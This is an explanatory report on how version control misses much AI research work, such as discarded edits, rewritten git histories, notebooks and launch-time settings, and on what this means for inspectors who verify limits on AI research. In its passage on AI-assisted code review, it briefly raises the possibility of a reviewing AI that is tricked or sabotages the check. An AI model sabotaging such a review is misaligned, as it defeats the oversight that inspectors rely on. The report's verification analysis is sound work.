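# AI research work that never enters version control

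## What version control records and which research changes it misses

Version control is software that saves successive states of a body of code, each with an author, a time and a message. Programmers use it to undo mistakes, combine the work of several people and find out when a bug was introduced. Git is the most widely used system. A project's files and their saved history make up its repository, and each saved state is a commit. AI companies keep code in repositories too, so these are an obvious first place to look for what research a company has done and whether people or AI systems did it. Repository forensics means using this history to work out what changed, when, and who or what changed it.

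Git records only what someone decides to save. It can therefore miss a good deal of AI research, including small changes that a researcher tries for an hour and abandons, and choices that never change a file in the repository.

### How git saves work

A researcher who joins a project starts by copying its repository to her own machine. The files she edits there are her working copy, and editing them does not change the project's recorded history. *Recording Changes to the Repository*, in Git's official handbook, explains the two steps needed to record an edit. The command `git add` places a file's present contents in a staging area, and `git commit` stores the staged contents as a new commit. If she edits the file again between the two commands, the commit contains the earlier version.

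Git does not track a new file until the researcher adds it. Kansas State University's *Staging and Committing*, a course text for beginners, notes that the repository has no saved version of these "untracked" files, so anyone who deletes one cannot get it back. Projects also commonly keep a list of files for git to ignore. The handbook's examples of what to put on that list include log files, in which programs record what happened while they ran.

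According to Git's description of its data model, a commit must contain a snapshot of every file in that version of the project, the ID of the commit or commits before it, an author and a committer with a time for each, and a message. The author made the change, and the committer, often the same person, put it into the repository. Git computes each commit's ID from its contents with a cryptographic hash, a function that reduces any data to a short fingerprint, so changing a commit changes its ID.

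Git stores each commit as a snapshot and compares snapshots to work out what changed, so the history shows only the net effect of the edits between two commits. Suppose a researcher commits a file in the morning with a learning rate of 0.001, which controls how much each training step changes the model. During the day she changes it to 0.01, then 0.0001, then 0.003, running an experiment each time, and commits again in the evening. The history will show one line changing from 0.001 to 0.003. The edits to 0.01 and 0.0001 are shadowed changes, which are edits that a later edit overwrote before the next commit, so no commit contains them. A later section covers how often this happens.

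The commit also has no field for the experiments she ran, their scores or her reasons for choosing 0.003, though she can include all of that in the commit message. The author line holds a name and an email address, and no required field distinguishes a person from an AI agent.

### Histories that people tidy

Even work that someone committed may later disappear from the history. In 2009, when git was still spreading, *The Promises and Perils of Mining Git*, by Bird, Rigby and colleagues, warned researchers against treating a git history as an account of what happened. The fourth peril it lists is that "Git history is revisionist". Rebasing lets a repository's owner reorder commits, delete some or squash several into one, and people commonly do this to clean up their work before others see it. The seventh peril matters even more for research. A developer makes a branch (a separate line of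 commits) for a new piece of work and shows it to colleagues. If they turn it down, the branch may disappear, which leaves the official repository with what the paper calls "success selected" work.

They also saw an advantage in every developer's copy of a git repository having its own history. Those private copies may hold false starts that the official one lacks. An inspector who asks only for the official repository could miss them.

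Two recent studies measured how much git history is rewritten, at least in public projects. Mockus (2026), in *Was It Never Collected, or Rewritten Away?*, used a public log of uploads to GitHub, the largest host of git repositories. The log records where a branch stood before and after each upload. If a branch stood at commit B and the next upload starts from the earlier commit A, someone has thrown B away. Mockus found that 25.47% of the 78 million repositories in the log had undergone at least one such "force-push". The rewriting erased 6.47% of all commits that the log had ever listed. Counting only the commits in today's visible histories therefore gives an undercount of 10.82%. This percentage is higher because Mockus left out of the total the commits that the comparison archive never collected. Three quarters of the repositories that Mockus could assess had lost nothing, while about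 a fifth had lost every commit they ever uploaded.

Rapaport, Pautet and colleagues (2025), in *Altered Histories in Version Control System Repositories*, found altered histories in a far lower share of repositories, 1.10% of 111 million. They compared successive visits by an archive that periodically copies public code. This method misses any commit that someone made and erased between two visits, which probably explains much of the gap. An inspector who copies a company's repository twice a year would miss such commits too. They also found changes to commit metadata as well as to code. In about 1.16 million cases the files stayed the same, and among these, 667,424 commits had a new author entry and 769,287 had a new date. Most such edits are presumably innocent, but repository forensics relies on the author and date fields to establish who did what and when.

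None of these repositories belongs to an AI company's private research group, where habits may be better or worse. Many companies forbid rewriting history on their main branch, but this protects only the commits that reach that branch.

### From idea to decision

*Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D* (Owen, 2024) draws on conversations with eight researchers from companies, nonprofits and universities. They described their work as a loop of hypothesis, experiment and result, and said they spent relatively little time thinking up hypotheses and a great deal coding and debugging. The full report, from the research group Epoch AI, divides the work into creating hypotheses, designing experiments, running them, analysing results, communicating, and studying others' work. Only designing and running experiments require much code that researchers might commit.

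An automated version of the same loop shows its steps in more detail. *Evaluating Governed LLM-Driven ML Experimentation* (Wong, 2026) describes a system in which a language model proposes one change at a time to a training script. A second program edits the script and runs it. A third, which the language model does not control, reads the score, keeps the change if the score beats the best so far, and records every attempt. Human researchers go through much the same steps, though in a less orderly way.

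| Step | What happens | Does it produce a commit? |
|---|---|---|
| Idea | A person or an AI agent thinks of something to try | No |
| Code | Someone edits a training, evaluation or analysis script | Only if someone then commits the edit |
| Settings | Someone fixes the learning rate, the dataset, the length of training | Only if the values sit in a tracked file and someone commits it |
| Run | A computer executes the code | No, unless a special tool makes one |
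| Result | Scores, plots and log files appear | Seldom, since projects often tell git to ignore logs |
| Decision | Someone keeps the change, drops it or tries another | Usually for a change worth keeping; dropping an edit requires no commit |

The last row accounts for most of what version control misses. Of the 1,445 attempts in Wong's experiments, 662 ran properly without improving the score and 547 failed. The system kept the remaining 236, or about one in six. Wong chose the tasks to test record-keeping, and some were deliberately hard on the system, so one in six is not an estimate of the rate at an AI company. Still, a researcher who committed only what worked would have left the other five sixths out of the history.

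Saved code alone may not be enough to reproduce a result, because training involves chance. *A Multivocal Review of MLOps Practices, Challenges and Open Issues* (2024), a survey of how organisations run machine-learning systems, points out that the same code can produce models of differing quality from one run to the next. The history of runs therefore holds information that the code does not, and the survey adds that it can help explain why a team decided to replace one model with another. From here on, "run record" means a stored description of one run: the code, any uncommitted changes, the settings, the data, the software environment and the results.

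Some tools tie runs to commits. *MLXP* (2024) describes one that can optionally check for uncommitted changes or untracked files in the working copy when a researcher launches an experiment. The paper justifies the check by explaining that people who write research code fast, and who may have little training in version control, do not always use git rigorously. *Multiversion Hindsight Logging for Continuous Training* (2023) describes a tool that commits automatically after every run. That tool would have preserved all of the morning's learning rates, provided that she wrote them in a file.

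### Why inspectors would look at code

An inspector here means a person or body entitled by law or agreement to check what research an organisation does. No such inspector exists yet for AI research in general, but several groups have been working out what one would need. Most of them start from a possible agreement between governments to slow or halt development of the most advanced AI. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues note that one state can't reliably see in detail what another state's computers are doing, so checking a rule about computations generally requires the cooperation of the state being inspected. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* said in June 2026 that the company expected to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. It added that training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos.

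Rules on research are harder to check than rules on large training runs because research may need little equipment. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) catalogued 28 mechanisms for checking research rules, from whistleblower rewards to search warrants, but did not take a view on which research an agreement should forbid. Twelve concern organisations that have declared themselves to the authorities, as OpenAI or Anthropic would have to, and two of those twelve directly involve repositories.

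One is AI-assisted code review, in which an AI system would screen all production and research code at such an organisation and flag anything that looks like forbidden research. Scher ranks it first in its group. Its main attraction is that no human inspector would need to see the company's secrets, because the system could report only that a piece of code implements, say, a novel training algorithm. Companies already use automated reviewers to look for bugs, so part of the technology exists, and Scher suggests that the screening might extend to experiment logs and research documents. The difficulties are that outsiders have to be sure the right review takes place every time it should, and that the reviewing AI has to be good at the job, hard to trick, and not itself trying to sabotage the check.

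The other mechanism is for the company to keep auditable records of important activities, such as meeting notes, code changes and computing workloads, and give inspectors selected parts on request. Scher considers this easier than stationing auditors inside the company and probably more acceptable to the company, but weaker as evidence. It comes tenth of the twelve. Inspectors could compare the records with things they can observe independently, such as product releases. In one variant, the company would enter its code in a cryptographically signed ledger for later audit. The nearest precedent is the Chemical Weapons Convention, under which states declare relevant activities and open facility records to inspectors.

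The first mechanism needs *all* the research code, and the second needs a record of every *important* activity. A reviewing AI that sees only commits will miss the afternoon's discarded edits, however capable it is. Scher's wider version, which also includes logs and documents, would catch some of them. Later sections cover whether a duty to keep records could catch the rest.

Anthropic's estimates of the share of its code written by its AI model, Claude, depend on which code is counted. The company reported that, as of May 2026, Claude had written more than 80% of the code merged into its codebase, while its leaders had publicly estimated 90% or more. According to a footnote, the higher estimate includes scripts and experimental code, and the lower one covers only lines merged to production. The difference between the figures does not measure the share of code that is never merged, because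 the lower figure is also affected by gaps in the company's system for attributing code, and the unattributed lines include some that other programs generated automatically. Still, since Anthropic's own estimate changes when experimental code is included, an outsider who can see only merged code should expect their estimate to differ from one that covers both.

### Which changes matter

An inspector wants a record of the changes that made a difference, not of every keystroke. The usual way to define such changes precisely is with a counterfactual. A *consequential change* is a change to code, settings, data or instructions to AI systems without which a later model or research decision would have been materially different. An effect on either is enough, so the definition covers both a new training method that ends up in a released model and an experiment that leads a team to give up a line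 of work, even if none of the experiment's code survives.

"Materially" has to exclude the effects of chance. In one of Wong's test campaigns, the system made 20 attempts to improve a classifier and kept four changes as the score rose from 0.7747 to 0.7827 (1 would be perfect). But when Wong trained the original version five times with different random starting points, the scores averaged 0.785, if anything slightly better than the changed version. All four changes would look like progress in a commit history, but it is doubtful whether any of them affected the model's quality.

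The serious objection to the counterfactual test is that it works only in hindsight. A failed experiment from March may turn out in September to be the reason a team avoided a dead end, and by then the files may be gone. Even in hindsight, applying the test strictly would mean repeating months of research with one change removed. Nobody will do that, so in practice someone who knows the work has to judge. The test also gives an odd result when two researchers find the same improvement in the same week. Removing either one alone would leave the final model the same, so neither counts as consequential under a literal reading. It is sensible to treat the two as one change, but a rule would have to say so explicitly.

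An alternative is to count only runs that use more than a fixed number of operations, but this could miss important research that needs little computing. The rule is easy to apply because an organisation can use it on the day, a machine can do the counting, and no one has to judge the value of an idea. The best evidence on how much computing important research uses comes from Barnett (2025), *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*. Barnett listed 36 innovations that went into two leading open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimated how much computing the original papers had used. Nine used a negligible number of operations. About half would have been possible within the computing used to train GPT-2, a 2019 model that is tiny by present standards. About half would also have been possible on no more than eight H100s, chips that large companies own in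 the many thousands. The original experiments on the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, ran on a single machine with eight older chips.

Some of the innovations that used a negligible number of operations still required many chips for a short time, because they concerned ways to spread work across chips. Barnett counted only the experiments that the papers reported, so the totals omit earlier failures and must be too low. Among innovations that used more than negligible amounts of computing, the requirements are rising by a factor of about 2.5 a year. Scher notes that many ideas that do well in small experiments disappoint in large ones, so a laboratory will eventually have to test a promising idea with a lot of computing. A threshold would catch the idea then, but the discovery would already be some months old.

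The compute test also captures work with no new ideas, since repeating a known recipe on a large cluster would exceed any threshold. Computing power is therefore a poor way to define which work matters. A company or regulator that must decide today what to keep can still reasonably use it as a first filter, without assuming that work below the threshold is unimportant.

### Three ways for a change to be missing

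When inspectors find no trace of a change in the commit history, there could be any of three explanations, which people tend to conflate.

A change with no commit may still be recorded elsewhere. An experiment-tracking program may have stored the settings, the computing cluster may have logged the job, or the AI agent that did the work may have left a transcript, a log of its prompts, outputs and actions. Asking for those records can fill the gap, but only someone who knows they exist can ask. Scher is fairly hopeful that such records exist, because research is difficult and people who do it benefit from writing things down.

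There may also be no record anywhere, in which case a right of access doesn't help. Only a duty to create the record beforehand would have helped. Wong ran a version of the automated system that logged only successful attempts, as a careless set-up might. Across two campaigns, it left no record of 43 out of 50 attempts. Wong picked the campaigns to include a very high failure rate, so this result is an illustration. In one campaign all 30 attempts failed, which left the log empty, as if the campaign had never taken place.

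In the third condition, the record exists but the inspector cannot read it. She may lack an account or the software for the system that holds it, or the company may withhold it to protect trade secrets. Harack and colleagues describe a tension between transparency and security for states, where showing enough to prove compliance may also expose what a state wants to protect. A company with valuable training methods is in a similar position. The inspector needs access rights or a technique for checking the contents without revealing them, and more record-keeping does not provide either.

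The same change can have a record elsewhere, a record an inspector cannot read, or no record anywhere, depending on what she can access and when she looks. When a developer amends a commit, git makes a new one and drops the old one from the branch. The old commit remains recoverable through the reflog, a private log of where each branch used to point. Git does not share reflogs when developers upload their work, so an inspector who has only a copy of the company's central repository cannot read the old commit. After a while the reflog entry expires and git may delete the commit, leaving no record unless another copy survives. Bird and colleagues noted the value of these logs in 2009, and also that an aggressive clean-up command can wipe them.

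### Hard cases

Git does not record a learning rate that a researcher types on the command line. *Multiversion Hindsight Logging for Continuous Training* describes a fictional scientist, Alice, who sets the learning rate and similar settings this way when she starts her training script. The script does not change, so Git reports a clean working copy, and the sort of check that *MLXP* describes would find no uncommitted changes. Yet the learning rate can decide whether training succeeds, so this is a change under the definition, and a consequential one if someone goes on to use or report the resulting model or result. The repository may also mislead readers, because scripts like Alice's contain a default value for use when nobody types one, and a reader would naturally assume that she used the default. The real value survives only if it was recorded elsewhere, such as in a run record or the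 cluster's job log.

A failed experiment that redirects the next one tests the second part of the definition. The researcher tries a change, sees the score fall, restores the old file and tries something different. The commit history shows the new attempt but not why she made it. One of Wong's results suggests how much such failures can contribute. On a task that involved training a small language model, the proposing AI could see a summary of earlier attempts and their outcomes in one set of attempts but not in another. All 120 attempts without the summaries failed outright, compared with about 41% of those with them. Information about past attempts, most of which a normal commit history would lack, can therefore determine whether later ones fail outright. The comparison doesn't prove anything general about failures, because the summaries also included successes and this kind of memory made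 little consistent difference on other tasks.

The plot in a notebook is a more awkward case. A notebook is a document in which a researcher runs code and sees the output, including charts, on the same page. Suppose a chart reveals that half of a dataset consists of duplicates, and the team drops the dataset from training. Both the removal of the dataset and the few lines of analysis behind the chart satisfy the definition of a consequential change, since without the analysis the team would have decided otherwise. If the list of datasets is in a tracked file, git records the removal as a one-line commit, but the analysis may never leave the notebook. It took perhaps a second of computing, which is too little for any threshold that anyone would propose to pick it up.

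Companies often use one AI model to grade another's answers during training, and the grader follows a written prompt. Suppose this prompt is stored in a database, where staff can edit it without touching code. Rewording it so that the grader prefers shorter answers will change what the trained model learns, perhaps more than a month of programming would. The repository does not show this change because it contains only the code that fetches the prompt. Which of the three conditions applies depends on details that an inspector would not think to ask about. If the database keeps old versions, there is a record elsewhere. If each edit overwrites the last, the earlier wording is lost unless a run record copied it. And if the inspector's warrant covers "source code", she may have no right to look at the database.

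In the last case, the repository records all of the code but not the AI research that led to it. In 2026 researchers at Anthropic set up teams of AI agents to work on a problem in AI safety. Each agent edited and ran code in its own sandbox (an isolated computing environment), and the agents proposed ideas, ran experiments and shared findings and code with one another. Suppose an engineer read the findings of such a team, liked one idea and wrote new code for it in the company's main repository. The commit would contain every line, under the engineer's name. An inspector could use this record to find out what the company's models contain, but would get the wrong answer about whether people or AI systems were doing the research, even though nothing in the record was false. The agents' experiments would be consequential by the counterfactual test, because the commit would not exist without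 them. The only evidence of that would be in the sandboxes, for as long as they lasted, and in any transcripts and messages someone chose to keep.

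## Notebooks and scratch scripts

Researchers who want a quick answer about a dataset or a model often open a notebook or write a short script that they expect to throw away. In a 2025 interview with Charter, *How Anthropic Uses Its Own Technology*, Anthropic's Alex Albert described researchers there using the company's coding agent, Claude Code, for "spinning up scripts, working within Jupyter Notebooks", the most widely used notebook program. This work can change what a team does next without ever reaching a repository. Even when a researcher commits a notebook, the saved file may not match what they ran.

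### What a saved notebook contains

A notebook consists of text cells and code cells. When the user runs a code cell, Jupyter sends the code to the kernel, a background program that executes it and keeps every variable in memory until someone restarts the kernel. The output appears under the cell. As Pimentel, Murta and colleagues (2019) explain in *A Large-scale Study about Quality and Reproducibility of Jupyter Notebooks*, the kernel also gives the cell a number, its execution counter, which shows when it ran relative to the others. The user can run cells in any order and run one several times. Editing or deleting a cell that has already run does not undo what the old code did to the variables in memory. The saved file holds only the current text of each cell, with its latest output and counter.

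Suppose a researcher has a file of 10,000 training documents, one per line, and wants to drop the longest. She saves this notebook:

| Counter | Code | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | `docs = sorted(open("docs.txt"), key=len)` | |
| 3 | `docs = docs[:len(docs) * 9 // 10]` | |
| 4 | `len(docs)` | 8100 |

The notebook's first cell loads 10,000 documents and sorts them from shortest to longest, the second keeps the shortest nine tenths, and the third counts them. Running the three cells in order gives 9,000. The notebook shows 8,100 because the researcher ran the second cell twice, and the second run removed a tenth of the 9,000 documents still in memory.

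If she commits this file, an inspector can read the three cells, the figure of 8,100 and the order in which the cells last ran. The inspector can tell from the missing counter value, 2, that something else ran in between, but not what it was. It could have been the second cell, as it was here, or a cell that she has since deleted. Without `docs.txt`, which may not be in the repository, the inspector cannot tell that 8,100 is wrong.

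Pimentel and colleagues also describe a case that leaves no gap in the counters. Suppose the second cell first kept four fifths of the documents, and after running everything once she changed it to nine tenths without rerunning it. The counters would still read 1, 2, 3, and the notebook would show an output of 8,000 next to code that gives 9,000.

### Why this work stays out of repositories

Git can store a notebook like any other file, but comparisons between versions are hard to read. The file is in JSON, a structured text format, and mixes the code with outputs and counters. Charts are stored as very long strings of characters. Rerunning a notebook can therefore change much of the file even if the code is the same. Some programmers advise removing the outputs before each commit to avoid this noise, and Jupyter's command for clearing them also removes the counters. In the example, that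 would remove the only two signs that anything odd had happened, the 8,100 and the missing 2.

Many notebooks are also stored outside any repository. A researcher may keep them in her home directory on a shared machine, or use a hosted service such as Google's Colab, which runs notebooks in the browser and saves them to the user's cloud drive.

People who know git well still tend not to use it for exploration. For *Variolite*, Kery, Horvath and Myers (2017) interviewed ten university researchers who analyse data, eight of them in fields related to computer science. Nine used version control for other projects, but only three used it for exploratory work. In a follow-up survey of 60 data scientists, most of them with graduate degrees in computer science, 48% did not use it for exploratory analysis. The most common reasons were that it was too cumbersome for the job, that respondents were not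 sharing the code, and that they did not need to go back to old versions.

The last reason is odd, because the same people kept a lot of old code. In the survey, 79% said they often commented code out, which means marking lines so that the computer skips them, and 72% at least occasionally copied a whole file to make a new version. Some interviewees explained that they never needed to "revert" because they still had everything they might want somewhere. This helps an inspector, since a committed script may contain rejected alternatives as commented-out lines, and a home directory may hold many near-identical scripts. But these copies seldom show which one produced which result, and seven of the ten interviewees were confused by names they had chosen themselves.

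*Managing Messes in Computational Notebooks* (Head, Hohman and colleagues, 2019) reports similar workarounds from eight data analysts and tool builders at a large software company. One copied useful snippets into separate files, and another gave a dataset a new name with each transformation. A third pointed out that you don't always know you are making versions of something until you already have. By then it may be too late to commit the first one.

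Keeping everything in the notebook also has drawbacks. *The Story in the Notebook* (2018), based on interviews with 21 data scientists, found that those who tried to keep a detailed history of their experiments ran into problems such as notebooks becoming harder to read. Rule, Tabard and Hollan (2018) heard much the same from 15 academic analysts, who described their notebooks as messy and often as personal. One had wanted Jupyter to track the work and was sad that it didn't. Another, after running the same thing with four different settings, did not know whether to note the four values or keep four cells, and sometimes gave up and started a new notebook.

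A scratch script normally runs from top to bottom in a fresh process, so it avoids the leftover variables that can cause confusion in a notebook. But its output goes to the screen or to a separate file, and once the researcher edits the script, nothing connects the old output to the code that made it. Scripts are at least as common as notebooks. *Casual Notebooks and Rigid Scripts* (Subramanian, Hamdan and Borchers, 2020) reports a survey of 83 people who program to analyse data, most of whom were not professional data scientists. About half used only scripts, about half used both, and hardly anyone used only notebooks.

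AI tools probably increase the amount of scratch code. According to Anthropic, 27% of the work its employees did with Claude consisted of tasks that nobody would otherwise have done, including exploratory work that would not have been worth doing by hand. Employees also said they tended to give Claude low-stakes jobs such as "throwaway debug or research code".

### How much happens between two saves

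The best direct evidence on how notebooks change comes from Titov, Grotov and colleagues (2025), in *Observing Fine-Grained Changes in Jupyter Notebooks During Development Time*. They logged every action in Jupyter while 11 students and 9 professionals spent up to a working day on a data-analysis task, a machine-learning task or both. The logs cover 29 notebooks and more than 100 hours of work. Participants ran cells 9,207 times, about 317 times per notebook, and deleted 730 cells, but a commit at the end of the day would have kept only one version of each notebook.

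Most of what it would have missed was minor. When participants re-ran a cell they had just run, they had changed about 13% of it on average, and many of the changes fixed typing errors or bugs. The largest group, 45% of the labels, was edits that adjusted the code, possibly to get a better result, and some of those could be consequential. The labels are rough, because an AI model assigned them and its labels overlapped with the researchers' in only 55% of the cases they checked. The participants were also competing on set tasks, so the study provides little evidence of how often an AI researcher's deleted cell would have mattered.

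### Re-running public notebooks

Several much larger studies have tested whether saved notebooks still work. Pimentel and colleagues collected 1.4 million notebooks from GitHub and tried to run 863,878 of them in the order of their execution counters. Only 24.11% ran without an error, and 4.03% reproduced the saved results. Among executed notebooks with a clear execution order, 36.36% had cells out of order and 76.90% had at least one gap in their counters. The average gap was about 13 executions. Each gap represents executions that the saved file doesn't record, though it may be harmless, since re-running a cell that only displays a table changes nothing.

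Some notebooks in the 96% may still accurately record what their authors did. Missing software libraries stopped about 29% of the attempted runs, and missing data files or wrong file locations stopped about 13%, but the authors may well have had those libraries and files. Another 15% or so failed because the code used an undefined name, which can point to a deleted cell, though the order in which the researchers ran the cells may have caused some of these failures.

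Nguyen, Gill and Gulzar (2025) separated these causes in *Are the Majority of Public Computational Notebooks Pathologically Non-Executable?* They tested 42,546 notebooks from repositories with at least four stars, GitHub's equivalent of a bookmark. Without changes, 81.5% failed, but the study put the share with errors beyond repair at only 21.3%. The other failures had causes such as missing files and libraries, which someone could in principle supply.

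However, a repair that makes a notebook run may not recover its history. In one case, a deep-learning tutorial showed valid output from a `softmax` function whose code was no longer in the notebook. The author had presumably run it from the kernel's memory. The researchers had a language model write a replacement, and for other notebooks the model made up input data in place of missing files. Such repairs help someone who wants to reuse the code, but someone inspecting the original work would see a function its author did not write or data its author never saw.

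More recent work addresses missing software. *Containing the Reproducibility Gap* (2026) describes a system that identifies the libraries a notebook needs and builds an isolated environment to run it in. In tests on 443 notebooks linked to biomedical papers, the system increased the number that could run. Plain scripts also often fail to run. *A Study of Scientific Computational Notebook Quality* (2026) cites a test of 9,078 files in the statistical language R, fewer than half of which ran even after an automatic clean-up.

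All of these studies looked at notebooks and scripts that people chose to publish. Rule and colleagues estimated that the people who had shared a notebook on GitHub by July 2017 made up 1.7% of Jupyter's users. They may not be typical, and they may tidy their notebooks before sharing them. The same study found that 43.9% of public notebooks with output had been run out of order, and treated this as a lower bound because some authors would have done a clean run before uploading. Tidying can also continue after the first upload. *Code Code Evolution* (2022) followed 2,574 notebooks across their commits, and according to Titov and colleagues' summary, 15.1% went from exploring data to explaining it, while 2.1% went the other way.

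The unpublished notebooks at an AI company are therefore probably messier than the public ones. They may also be easier to run, since an inspector on the premises could use the company's own data and software. So the 4% figure is a poor guide to what an inspector would find there. Even a large study of public notebooks can't show how many notebooks never reach a repository.

### From a notebook to production code

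Suppose the researcher with the 8,100 documents trains a small model on them and it scores better than one trained on all 10,000. She tells an engineer that dropping the longest tenth helps. The engineer writes a function for the company's data-processing code, adds tests and commits it with the message "Filter long documents; improves evaluation score".

The commit preserves the function, the tests, the date and the engineer's name, but not the researcher's experiments. It also preserves a mistake, because her experiment removed 19% of the documents and the new function removes 10%, so nobody has tested the filter that the company now uses. An inspector could read every line of the repository without finding this out, though the figure of 8,100 in the notebook would be a clue if the notebook survived.

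Five of the people Subramanian and colleagues interviewed said they kept "scratchpad" notebooks for unstructured work and based later analyses on them. Three of the five considered the scratchpads more important than the files with the production code, because the scratchpads helped them make sense of the output.

Rewriting a result as shared code doesn't preserve the research behind it, as the engineer's commit shows. A company could still argue with good reason that anything important eventually has to become shared code, so the repository will contain what matters. A large training run at an AI company needs code that other people can use and check, and if a filter affects a released model, some program must have applied it. One participant in the same study, who builds neural networks, said that the computing cluster accepted only scripts and that its managers frowned on notebooks because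 they tie up the machines. However, a script can run on a cluster without anyone committing it.

The reply fails altogether for analyses that change a decision without producing any code. Suppose a team is about to adopt a new training method because it raises a test score. A researcher opens the results in a notebook and finds that all of the gain comes from questions that had leaked into the training data. The team drops the method. There is nothing to rewrite, and the repository has no record that anyone considered the method. This use of notebooks is ordinary. *Eliciting Best Practices for Collaboration with Computational Notebooks* (2022) describes "disposable" notebooks, which data scientists make to explore a dataset quickly. The findings then guide their own or their team's next steps.

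A finding may survive in a message or a slide. Analysts interviewed by Rule and colleagues often shared results by email, slides or word-processor documents. One tried to put each finding into a single sentence and attached a PDF of the notebook, which colleagues typically ignored. An inspector should read the PDF, because it may be the only fixed copy of the code and chart as they were at the time.

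*How Anthropic Teams Use Claude Code* reports that Anthropic's data scientists used to build one-off notebooks "that get discarded", and now have Claude build permanent dashboards for studying how models perform in training and evaluations. This should leave more code behind, but committing a dashboard's code doesn't record what someone saw in the dashboard on a given day or what the team decided afterwards.

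### Tools that keep a notebook's history

Pimentel and colleagues recommend re-running a notebook from top to bottom before committing it. Doing so with a fresh kernel would have exposed the researcher's mistake, because the third cell would have shown 9,000. It would also have replaced the counters with 1, 2, 3 and overwritten the 8,100 her experiment had actually used. A company that enforced this habit would make final results easier to reproduce but lose evidence of how its researchers reached them.

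Jupyter keeps some history itself. When the user saves a notebook, it makes a spare copy called a checkpoint, but by default it keeps only one and overwrites it at the next save. The standard Python kernel also records the code it runs in a database in the user's home directory. Few inspectors would think to ask for that file, and it normally leaves out the results.

Head and colleagues built a notebook extension that silently logs every cell the user runs and archives every version of the outputs. When the user clicks on a result, the extension finds the code that produced it, including code from deleted cells, and can copy that code into a clean notebook. In their example, an analyst of chocolate ratings reduces 47 cells to 16 and leaves out 28 charts and other visual results. She would naturally share or commit the clean notebook. The other 31 cells, with whatever she tried and abandoned,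 remain only in the original notebook and the log, so an inspector would want the log.

The *Variolite* tool saves a version of a script each time the script runs, along with the settings, inputs and outputs. This links each result to its code, which an ordinary scratch script does not do. To save space, users can store a pointer to a large data file instead of a copy, but the record becomes inaccurate if the file changes. Users of tools that track whole training runs, covered in the next section, face the same choice.

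A log of code alone may not be enough to return a notebook to an earlier state, because the variables in memory may have taken hours to compute. *A System for Quantifying Data Science Workflows with Fine-Grained Procedural Logging* (2024) presents a log that survives kernel restarts and records each cell's code and result, so that one can reconstruct the kernel's state. *Enhancing Computational Notebooks with Code+Data Space Versioning* (2025) presents a system that saves the variables themselves along with the code. Its designers consulted six data scientists, five of them from Meta, Microsoft and start-ups, and two of the six wanted to restore old variables while keeping their present code. Saving variables is practical for a table of results, but it would take a lot of resources for a notebook that has a large model in memory.

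Where the history is stored also matters, because a log in a researcher's home directory disappears when she deletes it or the company wipes her account. Titov and colleagues' program could send each action to a remote server as it happened, and they could later replay a notebook step by step. A company could run a similar program for its research staff, but it would be close surveillance of their work, and the study's participants had agreed to it.

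Even a complete log would show what a researcher ran and what appeared on the screen, but not what she concluded unless she wrote it down, and many researchers don't. Rule and colleagues examined 145 notebooks that accompanied academic work, which one would expect to contain more explanation than usual. Of the notebooks with any text beyond headings, 88% described the steps of the analysis in that text, and only 34% explained the reasoning.

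## Settings changed when a run is launched

Programmers usually write a training program so that one version of the code can run hundreds of experiments. The values that differ between experiments, such as the learning rate or the mixture of training data, stay outside the main code. A launch setting is a value that the committed code does not fix and that someone supplies when a run starts or changes during the run.

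Choosing settings at launch is sensible engineering, since it avoids a new commit for every learning rate tried. But it means that a commit identifies only the program, not the settings used in a particular experiment. In one study of AI research agents, covered in a later section, most early experiments changed only the configuration.

### One commit, two experiments

A program can get its settings from several places. The repository normally contains a configuration file with default values. A researcher can override a default on the command line, as Alice did in the earlier example. She can also set an environment variable, a named value that the operating system passes to every program she starts from the same session. She may have set it hours earlier and forgotten it. On a shared cluster she usually submits a job script, a short file that lists the chips the job needs and the commands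 to run, which can also override defaults. The program may also fetch inputs by name from elsewhere, such as a dataset or the prompt for an AI grader.

Suppose a company is using reinforcement learning to train a model to answer programming questions. The training program has the model attempt each question, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Two researchers start from the same commit with no uncommitted changes.

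| Setting | Run A | Run B | Source of run B's value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rate | 0.00001 (default) | 0.00003 | Command line |
| Share of questions taken from real bug reports | 20% (default) | 70% | Job script |
| Points deducted per 1,000 words | 0 (default) | 0.2 | Environment variable |

The grader gives a correct answer 1 point and then deducts the length penalty. In run A, a correct answer scores 1 whether it has 500 words or 2,000. In run B, it scores 0.9 at 500 words and 0.6 at 2,000, so only run B rewards brevity. If each run uses 100,000 questions, run A trains on 20,000 bug reports and run B on 70,000. The two models could easily behave differently enough for the company to release one and drop the other. If it releases the model from run B, an inspector with the entire repository will find the settings for run A.

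Researchers often try many combinations of settings at once. Five learning rates, four data mixtures and three length penalties make 60 experiments, and a loop in a job script can launch them all from one commit.

Some teams write a separate configuration file for each experiment and commit it. The committed file then matches the settings used in the run, unless someone overrides them at launch. Hydra, a popular configuration tool for Python programs, saves the merged settings and the list of overrides in each run's output folder by default. These files are a useful start on a run record, but projects commonly tell git to ignore output folders, and people empty them when the disk fills up.

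### Changes in the middle of a run

Settings can also change after training has begun. *OPT* (Zhang, Roller and colleagues, 2022) gives an unusually frank account of this. It describes the training of OPT-175B, a Meta language model that roughly matched OpenAI's GPT-3 and was trained on 992 chips.

The team planned to raise the learning rate linearly to a peak of 0.00012 over the first 2,000 steps, then lower it to a tenth of the peak over 300 billion tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads. But the loss, the measure of error that training is meant to reduce, sometimes rose sharply. When it did, the team went back to an earlier checkpoint (a saved state of the partly trained model), lowered the learning rate and continued from there. Early in training they also tightened gradient clipping, which limits the size of the correction computed at each step, from 1.0 to 0.3. They reported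 that the learning rate changes clearly affected the model's error on text held back from training.

The team replaced AdamW, the method that turns each correction into an update of the model, with a simpler method, but switched back when progress soon stalled. Comparing the settings at the start and end of the run would not reveal either switch. The team also moved to a newer version of Megatron, a software library, during training, so no single description of the software fits the whole run.

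Hardware failures added at least 35 manual restarts and, by the team's estimate, more than 70 automatic ones. Each restart is another launch at which someone could change a setting, so a full record of such a run is a list of segments. Each entry needs the checkpoint it started from, the steps it covered, and the code and settings in force. The list should include segments the team abandoned when the loss shot up, because they explain why the settings changed, even though they contributed nothing to the final model.

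Meta published its logbook of the run separately from the code, and Zhang and colleagues referred readers to it for the exact details of the clipping change. Someone with only the planned schedule would have the wrong learning rate for part of the run.

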